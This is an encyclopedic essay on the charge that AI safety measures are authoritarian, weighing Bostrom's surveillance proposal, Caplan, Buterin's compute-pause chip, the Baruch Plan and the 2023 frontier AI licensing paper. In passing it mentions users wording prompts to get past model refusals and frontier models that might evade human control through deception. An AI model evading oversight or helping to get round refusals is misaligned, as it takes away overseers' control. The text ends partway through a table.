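# AI risk, political ideology and the charge of authoritarian control

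## What the charge says and where it comes from

AI safety advocacy is public argument for measures to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These measures range from mandatory disclosure of companies' safety tests to a halt in development. Many advocates worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Their proposals mainly target frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies make. Critics say such measures are authoritarian, or would become so, because they would give a government power that citizens, courts and elections cannot effectively check. Some critics use the word totalitarian, which describes an authoritarian government that also seeks to control most of private life and thought.

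The writer Brian Chau made the charge bluntly in *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, a From the New World newsletter post about a July 2023 paper on licences for frontier AI. He described the paper as the work of people close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work, and said they were "independently coming to the conclusion that total authoritarianism is necessary". He closed with a sentence in quotation marks that calls freedom the enemy. It looks like a quotation from the paper but is Chau's own paraphrase.

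Elsewhere in the post, Chau grants that the plan targets AI and hardware companies, not ordinary users, and he thinks it would work unless legislators, voters or courts stopped it. A plan that they could stop falls short of totalitarianism. Chau partly anticipates this objection, because he expects determined officials to go ahead whatever the constitution says.

### Three camps

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares the three main positions in the debate about AI risk by reading one manifesto from each. The manifesto for those who warn of existential risk comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI predicts that an AI far more capable than people would pursue goals of its own and wipe humanity out, either directly or as a side effect. It wants governments to coordinate on a global "off switch" for AI development.

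Accelerationism is the view that companies should develop AI as fast as possible and that restraint is the greater danger. The comparison represents this view with the 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who holds that technology can solve any material problem and that free markets are the way to get it. He presents regulators as obstacles, and Oldenburg and Papyshev observe that he often dismisses his critics as "Luddites" or "communists".

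Scholars in the remaining camp study harms that AI already causes, such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents them in the comparison. DAIR wants communities to help design the technologies that affect them, and it defends their right to refuse those technologies. This camp generally favours regulation, and Oldenburg and Papyshev credit it with influence on the European Union's AI Act. Chau considers this camp worse than the existential-risk camp. He thinks its members want to control what AI systems produce, and he sees no way to police that output without policing what ordinary people write.

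Oldenburg and Papyshev lend the authoritarian charge some support, finding that writers on existential risk lean toward centralised, expert-led control and give little room to democratic deliberation. However, they compare only one text from each camp, and MIRI is at the strict end of the existential-risk camp. Other people who fear a catastrophe ask only for published safety plans and incident reports.

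Some writers also doubt the three-way map. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) calls the usual opposition between AI "ethics" (present harms) and AI "alignment" (making advanced systems pursue the goals people intend) a caricature. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, likewise describes a range of competing voices. They include Dario Amodei, who warns about AI and runs Anthropic, a company that builds it, and the populist strategist Steve Bannon, neither of whom fits any of the three camps well. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023) treats the whole quarrel as a contest over who will hold control and who will answer for it, so on its account the accusers want power as much as the accused do.

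Many versions of the charge mention effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded it, and some members came to favour "longtermism", the idea that preventing existential catastrophes should take priority over short-term causes. Rich donors followed, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and who was later convicted of fraud. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, estimates that such donors have put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI, with Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, by far the largest source. Some of the money has gone to groups that campaign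 for heavy regulation or a pause, while Open Philanthropy has paid for technical safety research, including research at AI companies. By September 2026 the movement had become a target in American national politics.

### Four versions of the charge

Chau's post runs together four accusations, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. Necessity: effective prevention of an AI catastrophe requires pervasive control, so whoever wants the prevention must accept the control.
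2. Drift: institutions that governments build for safety will later serve other ends, such as censorship.
3. Motive: the advocates want power or profit.
4. Association: the advocates belong to a suspect ideology.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a more measured case for the necessity version in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). He argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons, which require uranium and centrifuges that are scarce and have few other uses. AI development requires data and compute (the computing power used to train or run a model), both of which have endless innocent uses. To stop only the dangerous work, a government would have to watch scientists in real time and judge every possible use of what they were making. Thierer doubts this would succeed, since rogue states and private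 groups would ignore the rules, but he warns that it would open the way to "highly repressive state controls on communications, individual movement and other activities". He mainly criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2019 that some technologies might justify global surveillance.

The evidence on this is largely technical. If dangerous AI can come only from huge data centres full of specialised chips, inspectors can watch the data centres and leave everyone else alone. If a hobbyist can build it at home, narrow controls fail and the pressure for broad ones grows. Thierer leans toward the second view, but for the claim that AI research needs only standard consumer hardware he cites an article from 2016, before companies began to train frontier models on thousands of chips at once. He does accept that autonomous weapons and automated policing with facial recognition may require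 some precautions.

Thierer also uses the advocates' own concept against them by quoting the line "Global totalitarianism is its own existential risk," which Maxwell Tabarrok published in 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. A world government that nobody could ever remove would fit that concept, since it would be a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

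A critic making the drift version of the charge can concede that a measure is modest when it passes. Chau predicts that regulators would capture the AI companies and deputise them to censor people, and he offers social media as a precedent. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's adviser on AI, warned in June 2026 that government ownership of AI could end in mass surveillance and a "CCP-style social credit system", in which access to services depends on approved behaviour (Fortune, 2026). Sacks was attacking state ownership, which few safety laws involve, but the same reasoning applies to any agency with real power. Judging such a claim takes more than reading the bill, because it depends on what comparable agencies did with their powers over decades as well as on whether the law contains safeguards such as expiry dates, narrow definitions and judicial review. It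 also depends on what a government could do without the law, since a state can start using AI for surveillance without a safety agency.

The motive version is often an accusation of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Chau says that licences would suit OpenAI, DeepMind and other large developers. Sacks instead blamed effective altruist donors, whom he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex", for public distrust of AI in November 2025 ("doomer" is a hostile label for a person who thinks AI may well cause human extinction). His evidence, as Roytburg reports it, was that 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in so many ways that this gap is very weak evidence of what donors caused. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes in defence of effective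 altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaire donors promote. Better evidence on motive would include lobbying records, funders' grants, and whether companies support rules that go against their own interests.

The association version of the charge needs proof of membership and proof that membership matters. Weiss-Blatt's map of the field lists hundreds of organisations, which she calls a "top down" movement. Adelstein answers that the groups are "more fragmented and less sinister" than that. The map shows that many of them have common funding, but this doesn't establish common direction. Dissent inside the field, such as Tabarrok's warning, also makes membership a poor guide to a person's politics. *Democratising Risk*, an essay from within the academic study of existential risk, urges the field to "democratise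 its judgement" and to admit the moral assumptions in its analyses.

Even proof that the people warning about AI have bad motives or strange beliefs would not change the danger. Whether an AI system could escape its developers' control, or help someone make a pathogen, depends on the system and the world around it. Adelstein argues that wealthy donors taking a risk seriously is no argument against the risk. Motives do matter when the public has to rely on testimony it cannot check. They also matter when rules are designed, since a company with something to gain may write an exemption for itself. The same skepticism should apply to critics with money in the industry, including Sacks and Andreessen.

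The necessity and drift versions of the charge concern the harm the remedy would do, so they don't settle whether the risk is real either. Someone could fully accept the necessity version and still support the remedy, and Chau says he has met people who do: "if we don't do totalitarianism we'll all die!"

### Older forms of the argument

The drift version owes much to *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), in which the economist Friedrich Hayek attacked central economic planning. Hayek argued that a planner has to rank the aims of millions of people, and that no democratic majority agrees on such a ranking. In his account, parliaments therefore hand the decisions to officials, whose discretion grows until people with few scruples about using force take charge. He objected to discretion far more than to rules. He accepted general laws that everyone knows in advance, and he thought a free economy could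 include limits on working hours and on the use of poisons. A follower of Hayek could consistently oppose an agency that approves AI models case by case and accept a fixed duty to report accidents.

Two years later the United States proposed an international body with sweeping powers over a single technology. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb, had campaigned for something similar. The magazine Inkstick quotes an appeal for "international control with teeth in it and placed above the sovereignty of nations". Atomic scientists also backed *One World or None* (1946), a nine-minute animated film about what a bomb would do to the United States. According to the National Film Preservation Foundation, its narrator argued that the only defence was for the world community to seek control of the weapon.

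American officials turned the idea into policy. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's summary, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 proposed a global authority over every part of the nuclear fuel cycle that could lead to weapons, with peaceful uses left to individual countries. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and an end to the great powers' veto in such cases. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and abstained when the proposal came to a vote on December 31, 1946. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the plan had failed within months.

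Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the episode for lessons about AI. They conclude that proposals which would normally look naive or extreme can become official policy once people believe that survival is at stake, which is what critics of AI safety advocacy fear. But they judge that any one of several causes, including mistrust and conflicting interests, would have been enough to defeat the plan. They caution that AI is a harder case because private companies develop it, its economic uses are far wider than those of nuclear technology in the 1940s, and outsiders find it harder to verify what a developer is doing.

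The film's title named two outcomes, and neither has happened in the eighty years since. This should lower confidence in anyone who says that only total control can prevent disaster, though one lucky escape does not show that the danger was small. David Lilienthal, who had helped write the first American plan, later decided that its approach had been misguided. Zaidi reports in *Technological Internationalism and World Order* that Lilienthal changed his mind because atomic energy had not turned out as he and the other experts of the 1940s expected.

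In the 1970s the threat was ecological. The economist Robert Heilbroner wrote in *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974) that humanity might survive the environmental crisis only under governments "capable of rallying obedience far more effectively" than a democracy could. EBSCO's *Heilbroner Predicts Growth Limits* presents this as a forecast. Kirkus Reviews (1974) read it as a recommendation, describing the book's main message as a "call" for a static society that could rally obedience, even though Heilbroner was plainly pained by his conclusions. The political scientist William Ophuls similarly argued in *Ecology and the Politics of Scarcity* (1977) that liberal democracy had grown up in an age of abundance and that scarcity would push societies toward stronger rule by people with ecological competence.

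Predicting that survival will require an authoritarian government is different from wanting one, and critics of AI safety advocacy often confuse the two, as Kirkus did. The prediction can also be wrong. Democracies cut air pollution through ordinary legislation and agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although climate change remains a much harder problem. Authoritarian governments have not reliably protected nature. Egypt's government used its centralised authority to protect the Sinai desert from the early 1980s, then lifted protections two decades later when tourism and economic pressure made development attractive.

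### Five questions for any safety measure

Whether a measure can fairly be called authoritarian depends on how it works. Five questions help identify the relevant features, and the Baruch Plan is a good test case because Baruch described in detail how it would work.

1. Whom does the measure control? A duty on a few companies threatens ordinary liberty less than a duty on everyone who owns a computer. Baruch's authority would have governed states, mines and nuclear plants. Private citizens came under it if they ran a nuclear operation, or if they held a bomb or bomb material illegally.

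2. What do the authorities watch? Inspecting buildings, chips or company records is a different matter from reading private messages. Baruch wanted continuous surveys of the world's uranium and thorium, and guaranteed entry for inspectors. He did not ask for surveillance of the general population.

3. Who decides, and can courts overrule them? Here the plan looks worst. The authority would have issued the licences, run the dangerous plants and inspected the rest, and no great power could have vetoed a punishment. Baruch invoked the Nuremberg trials as a model for punishing individuals, but he named no court in which a country or a scientist could challenge the authority itself.

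4. Can a later government undo the measure? Baruch proposed to introduce control in stages and to keep re-examining the line between dangerous and harmless work. He did not explain how a country could leave. Lilienthal's change of mind shows the cost of that omission, since a permanent institution would have locked in a picture of the technology that its own designers came to reject.

5. Does the measure restrict speech or research? The authority would have held the "sole and exclusive right" to study atomic explosives, while other atomic research stayed open under licence. AI makes this question harder, because a developer can publish a model as a file that anyone may copy. Chau regards code as speech that the First Amendment to the American constitution protects. If courts agree with him, a licence to release a model begins to resemble a licence to print.

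## A philosopher's case for global surveillance

Bostrom's 2019 paper, Thierer's main target, appeared in the journal *Global Policy* while Bostrom worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It covers dangerous technology in general and takes many of its examples from biology and nuclear physics. AI appears mainly as the tool that would make mass surveillance affordable.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and others grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. He also points out that people cannot un-invent things.

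Bostrom uses the atomic bomb to show what he means by luck. Its ingredients are so hard to produce that only nine states have the weapon. He imagines a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Keeping the method secret would fail because other physicists would discover it. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, after a few cities had burned, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing the wrong materials.

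His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three parts:

- Weak preventive policing: states cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from committing a crime, even one that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
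- Weak global governance: no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives: many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. That is far worse than both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined, but well short of extinction. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

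### Which dangers call for surveillance

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls into four types, each with a named example. "Easy nukes" stands for any technology that lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. The more harm such a technology can do, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilisation. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small atomic bomb, but civilisation probably would not survive if the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release.

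"Safe first strike" covers technologies that give powerful actors, usually states, a reason to attack. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which each superpower could track and destroy the other's missile submarines, so that whoever struck first would survive. In "worse global warming", millions of people each gain a little from an act that does slight damage, and the combined damage ruins everyone. "Surprising strangelets" covers accidents, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Bostrom considers that accident extremely unlikely, but he recalls that American scientists predicted 6 megatons for a 1954 hydrogen bomb test that yielded 15.

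Universal surveillance is central only to the "easy nukes" scenario. It is less needed against polluters, who can be held responsible for their emissions afterwards. Bostrom thinks stronger control of citizens could just as well make war between rival states more likely, since the bloodiest wars depended on governments that could effectively tax, conscript and persuade their populations.

Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might make a safe first strike possible. In a note, he puts a race for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in the same category, because a leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or lose its lead to someone more reckless. The dangerous actors in such a race are few and conspicuous, and they need an enforceable agreement. A critic who cites Bostrom to show that AI safety requires watching everybody is therefore relying on a remedy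 he proposed for a different kind of danger.

AI could still lead to easy nukes indirectly, by helping ordinary people invent or build weapons. This is the central worry of Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). He calls a cheap and simple procedure for catastrophic harm a "recipe for ruin", and he expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of such recipes. He thinks even a perfectly obedient system would be dangerous if a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that sought weapons to kill nearly everyone, had it.

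### Why the milder remedies fall short

A vulnerable world could in principle make itself safe in four ways: restrict technological development, change people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. Bostrom expects only limited help from restricting technology. Stopping all invention everywhere is unrealistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He still wants to slow especially dangerous lines of work and speed up protective ones, a principle he calls differential technological development. One of his examples of dangerous work is laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that could make bombs easier to build. But changing the order in which technologies are developed cannot help for long if no adequate defence is ever found.

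Bostrom suggests that changing people's motives enough to halve the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require. Suppose 10,000 people are willing to attack, and the number needed to cause devastation is between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Reducing the group to 5,000 helps only if the weapon needs more than 5,000 attackers, which has a probability of about 7.5% (log 2 divided by log 10,000).

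Bostrom finds similar gaps in narrower measures. Censorship cannot stop someone from rediscovering an idea, and export controls cannot help when the ingredients are common household items. The threat of punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Having ruled these out, he turns to preventive policing for dangers from individuals and global governance for dangers from states. He thinks the two together would handle most vulnerabilities.

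If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, every country would have to monitor its citizens closely or find an equally reliable safeguard. Bostrom writes that a state that refused to do either because its constitution protects privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. This is the harshest passage in the paper, and critics can fairly quote it if they also mention that it assumes such a pathogen.

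### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom illustrates full-strength policing with a "high-tech panopticon", a name that recalls Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century prison design, in which one guard could watch every inmate. In this scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, including most buildings and vehicles.

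The imagined system has some protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation requires them, while other people and AI systems watch the officers. In one variant Bostrom sketches, the AI sends an anonymous clip to 100 random citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten vote to investigate. In another, only people on a list "of heightened concern" wear the tag. He says in a note that he chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how governments could use such a system.

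Bostrom calculates that if the price of monitoring one person fell to about $140 a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of global output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that would have been about $1.1 trillion a year, which was below 1% of world output after adjusting for price differences between countries and slightly above it at market exchange rates. He adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many forms of crime. That saving assumes the tag is used honestly, but a government could also use it to find dissidents at the same low cost.

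### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom says the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance. He says this reason is about as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and that other reasons may outweigh it. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments on whether the world should move in this direction. Some news coverage in 2019 reduced his paper to the stronger claim that only mass surveillance can save humanity.

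In practice, he suggests starting with partial measures, most of them in biology. Governments could track key materials, require background checks in certain laboratories, and leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anyone buy a machine. These measures would control a small profession and its suppliers.

He explores much more drastic steps without recommending them. He predicts that after the loss of several cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also observes that the hypothesis alone gives no reason to insist on legitimate means, since one dominant superpower that could impose safety on everyone else would be enough.

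Bostrom concedes several dangers. Better tools of control could protect despots from rebellion, an intolerant majority could use surveillance to impose its will on every part of life, and people who feel watched might stop saying anything provocative. A world government would be a single point of failure, since a faction with a pernicious ideology could capture it and never allow an alternative. But he says he will spend little space on such objections because they are already well known, so the paper reads as a one-sided case despite its disclaimers.

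He comes closest to advocating surveillance when he discusses timing. A dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, too little time to build a surveillance system, so he considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to switch it on. He suggests that the system could require permission from several independent parties before it operates, and he thinks the remaining risk might be worth accepting. His proposal is a strong example for critics who make the drift version of the charge, that safety institutions will later serve other ends.

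### How the risk grows with the number of actors

A short formula shows when Bostrom's reasoning leads to mass surveillance and when it doesn't. Let N be the number of independent actors able to cause a catastrophe, and p the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 0.1%, each actor has a 99.9% chance of not causing a catastrophe in a given year. If there are 1,000 actors, the chance that none of them causes one is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% risk of catastrophe.

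| Actors able to cause a catastrophe | Yearly chance for each | Yearly risk to the world |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | about 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | about 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001% | about 1% |

The necessity version of the charge therefore depends on how many actors can do the harm. With ten companies, the risk is about 1%, and inspectors can visit them all. With 1,000 actors, each must be a hundred times safer to keep the risk at 1%. With a million, each can have at most a one in 100 million chance of causing a disaster in a year, and it is hard to see how any authority could ensure that without watching people closely.

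Bostrom also says in a note, without giving the formula, that the probability that at least one actor acts approaches certainty as the number of independent actors grows. This holds for well-meaning people too. If any of a thousand scientists can publish a dangerous design, whether it gets published depends on the one who most underestimates the danger.

The formula also shows a limit of narrow controls, since ten actors over a hundred years produce the same 63% chance as 1,000 actors in one year. Having fewer actors makes a failure less likely in any given year, but the risk still has to fall eventually, through safer methods or better defences. The formula also assumes that actors fail independently. Companies that rely on the same safety techniques may succeed or fail together, which makes the chance of at least one failure lower than the formula gives. Competition among many companies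 can raise that chance by making all of them less careful.

Whether destructive power is spreading to more people is disputed. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on his blog, the economist Robin Hanson says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more damage over time with guns, germs, poison, hacking or anything similar. He also warns against designing policy around extreme and very unlikely cases, as lawyers warn that hard cases make bad law. His demand for data is reasonable, and Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely his own hypothesis is to be true. *Democratising Risk* challenges the whole field on this weakness by calling for up-to-date methods of risk assessment.

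But a flat trend is only modest reassurance about a black ball, which by definition would break the trend. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, said the atomic bomb would never go off. He could not have learned otherwise from the earlier history of explosives. For AI, the trend that matters is in how much compute a dangerous system requires, and as it falls, N rises.

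### Permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), which Bostrom co-edited eleven years before his paper on the vulnerable world, contains one of the best arguments against that paper's conclusion. In a chapter called "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan treats a world dictatorship that lasts a thousand years as a disaster in the same class as asteroids and plagues, and suggests that an eternal one might be worse than extinction.

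He begins by asking why totalitarian regimes have ended. He argues that economic failure is a poor explanation, because Stalin and Mao were secure while millions of their subjects starved. The regimes softened when new leaders, Khrushchev and later Gorbachev in the Soviet Union and Deng Xiaoping in China, no longer wished to sacrifice lives and wealth. Those leaders had lost faith partly because they could see richer and freer countries. A regime can shut out such comparisons, as North Korea does, but it then falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals and nothing to be compared with, so it could stagnate safely for ever.

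This objection applies more strongly to Bostrom's global governance than to his freedom tag. Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last longer, because he sees secret doubters inside the ruling party as the real threat to such a regime. He worries more about brain scans, genetic screening for obedience, and drugs that would keep a dictator alive. But he was writing about devices like the two-way television in George Orwell's *1984*. A tag that recorded every private conversation between officials, with AI to interpret the recordings, might expose many of those doubters.

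Caplan also estimates probabilities, which he calls guesswork. He gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government emerges within a thousand years and lasts at least a thousand more. That estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. Genetic screening for personality would lower the 5% estimate to 3% if parents controlled it and raise it to 10% under extensive government regulation. The 5% and 25% estimates are consistent only if Caplan thought a single world government at most 20% likely.

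Caplan's figures allow a rough estimate of the risk in Bostrom's remedy. Moving from many countries to one would add about 25 percentage points to the chance of a thousand-year tyranny. That increase would be far too great to accept for protection against a remote danger, but worth accepting to avoid near-certain destruction. Caplan agrees, writing that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without decisive action. He and Bostrom agree about the trade-off but disagree about how often predictions of doom turn out to be right. Caplan concludes from the twentieth century that "moderation and inaction are underrated", and he fears that exaggerated warnings will become the excuse for a world government.

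The two catastrophes also differ in severity. A civilisation that lost 15% of its people could recover within a few generations, while Caplan's dictatorship might never end. Longtermists should therefore be especially reluctant to risk the dictatorship in order to prevent the deaths.

Caplan did not find his own chapter very alarming. In a 2008 blog post for Econlib, he wrote that he had never lost sleep over the idea that campaigns against global warming or asteroids would end in totalitarianism. He was no more worried about AI, and said that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that concerned him.

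### Defence instead of monitoring

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and also that AI could make tyranny permanent. Even the most despotic emperors had limited attention and relied on other people to carry out their orders, but AI can watch everyone, and robot soldiers will not refuse to fire. Buterin fears that a political elite of 500 people, or a board of five, could keep a whole country under tight control.

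His alternative is "d/acc", where the d stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. It calls for speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving more power to a central authority. In *d/acc* (2025), his update of the proposal, he quotes Bostrom's description of the freedom tag and objects that the danger often comes from the centre. He points to the Covid pandemic, which he says government-funded research may have started (its origin remains in dispute), and to the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

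The proposal overlaps with Bostrom's differential technological development. Buterin adds the condition that defence should not depend on good people being in charge. His examples include air filters, wastewater testing, vaccines that any modern clinic could make from open instructions, and software with a mathematical proof of security. He also favours cryptography that lets people share health data without revealing who they are.

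Defence works best against disease. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filtered air halves that number to 1.5, and masks and home isolation cut the remainder by 40%, each case leads to 0.9 new ones, just below the one needed to sustain the outbreak, so it dies out. This happens whoever released the virus, so the number of possible attackers matters much less than it does for policing. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades away because 60% of people follow simple precautions. But the same measures would not stop an engineered virus that spread three times as easily, because each case would still lead to 2.7 new ones.

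The formula gives a target for defences against other kinds of attack. To cut the yearly risk from 1,000 actors from 63% to 1%, defences must stop 99 of every 100 attacks that would otherwise succeed. Two layers that each stop nine in ten attacks would be enough if they fail independently. Secure software might reach that standard, since one fix can protect millions of machines. Nuclear weapons are much harder to defend against, and Bostrom suspects that protection against them may be technologically impossible.

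Nielsen calls a threat "dominant" if it would be extremely difficult to defend against whatever else people had invented. He considers a cheap way to make a black hole on Earth logically possible but implausible. Self-replicating microscopic machines worry him more, and he thinks preventing their development might be the only way to stop them. He also doubts that protective inventions are always distinct from dangerous ones. Buterin recommends linking brains to computers so that people can keep up with AI, but such links might create new opportunities for abuse as well as help against a rogue system. Buterin's historical examples are encouraging, but smog and damage to the ozone layer built up over decades, which gave people time to correct their mistakes. With a superintelligent system, people might get only one attempt.

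Buterin says the most compelling objection came from AI safety advocates, who told him that superintelligence might arrive before the defences did. His first answer is legal liability for AI users, for the companies that supply and develop AI, and perhaps for the owners of insecure equipment that an AI takes over. Liability would push many people to improve their defences without a central planner, though he admits it would not restrain armies.

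If liability proved too weak, he would support a "soft pause" that cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Each industrial AI machine would contain a chip that shut it down unless three international bodies all signed an authorisation every week. At least one of them would have no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every machine, so the bodies could not quietly exempt a favoured army or company. A leading advocate of decentralisation thus proposed a form of global governance, though one very different from Bostrom's panopticon.

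| Question | Bostrom's freedom tag | Buterin's chip |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it control? | Everyone | Owners of industrial AI hardware |
| What do the authorities watch? | Everything each person does and says | The hardware, through random inspections |
| Who decides, and can courts overrule them? | Officers at monitoring stations; he describes no role for courts | Three international bodies, each with a veto; he describes no role for courts |
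| Can a later government undo it? | With difficulty, since it could help rulers stay in power | The pause would last one or two years, but the chips would remain |
| Does it restrict speech or research? | It would record whatever people type and read | It would halt research that needs large amounts of compute |

The chip would let any one of the three bodies shut down most of the world's AI by withholding a signature, and Buterin does not explain who would choose those bodies or remove them. He does say that having to go online every week would be annoying enough to discourage governments from extending the scheme to home computers. That safeguard may weaken, because he also expects that a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. He therefore calls both liability and the pause stopgaps, useful only if people build the defences in the meantime.

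## The 2023 proposal to license frontier AI

The plan that Chau called totalitarian looked much more like ordinary business regulation than Bostrom's freedom tag, which was a thought experiment, or Buterin's chip, which was a last resort. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out how a government might oversee the most capable AI models, with licences as the strictest option. Its 24 authors worked at universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies, and did not necessarily endorse every claim in it. Licensing already had influential supporters, including Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND.

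### Why regulate the model itself?

The proposal concerns foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. It defines frontier AI as foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Its examples are helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. According to the proposal, no model of 2023 had reached this level.

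Many AI rules apply where AI is used, such as in a police force or a power station. "Frontier AI Regulation" gives three reasons why such rules would miss the worst dangers. The first is the "unexpected capabilities problem". As developers add compute and data, a model's average error falls smoothly, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, have appeared suddenly. Users also find new abilities after release. For example, telling a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems.

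Some researchers think the sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. At 50% accuracy per step, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Steady improvement at each step therefore looks like a leap in the final score. Anderljung and colleagues reply that the final result is often what matters, since people care whether a self-driving car crashes, not how close it came to avoiding the crash.

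The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from causing harm. They can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding wordings that get past the refusals. A model also uses the same skill to write propaganda as to write a company newsletter, and the developer cannot see the context that makes a request harmful.

The proliferation problem is that models spread. Training a leading model in 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although later work found that the imitation fell short.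 Thieves can also steal an unreleased model.

If a dangerous ability can go unnoticed, survive the safeguards and then reach criminals, rules for hospitals and power companies will not contain it. The proposal therefore called for oversight to begin during training.

### Standards, visibility and licences

The proposal has three parts. Experts, academics and consumer representatives would help write safety standards. Regulators would learn about frontier AI development through registration, company disclosures, audits and whistleblower protections. Governments would seek compliance by encouraging voluntary certification, empowering an authority to impose fines, or requiring licences.

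The proposed standards would make developers test for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine the model, and repeat a lighter assessment after release, perhaps every three months. The results would determine how a company could release the model:

| Result of the assessment | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school biology questions | No extra restrictions |
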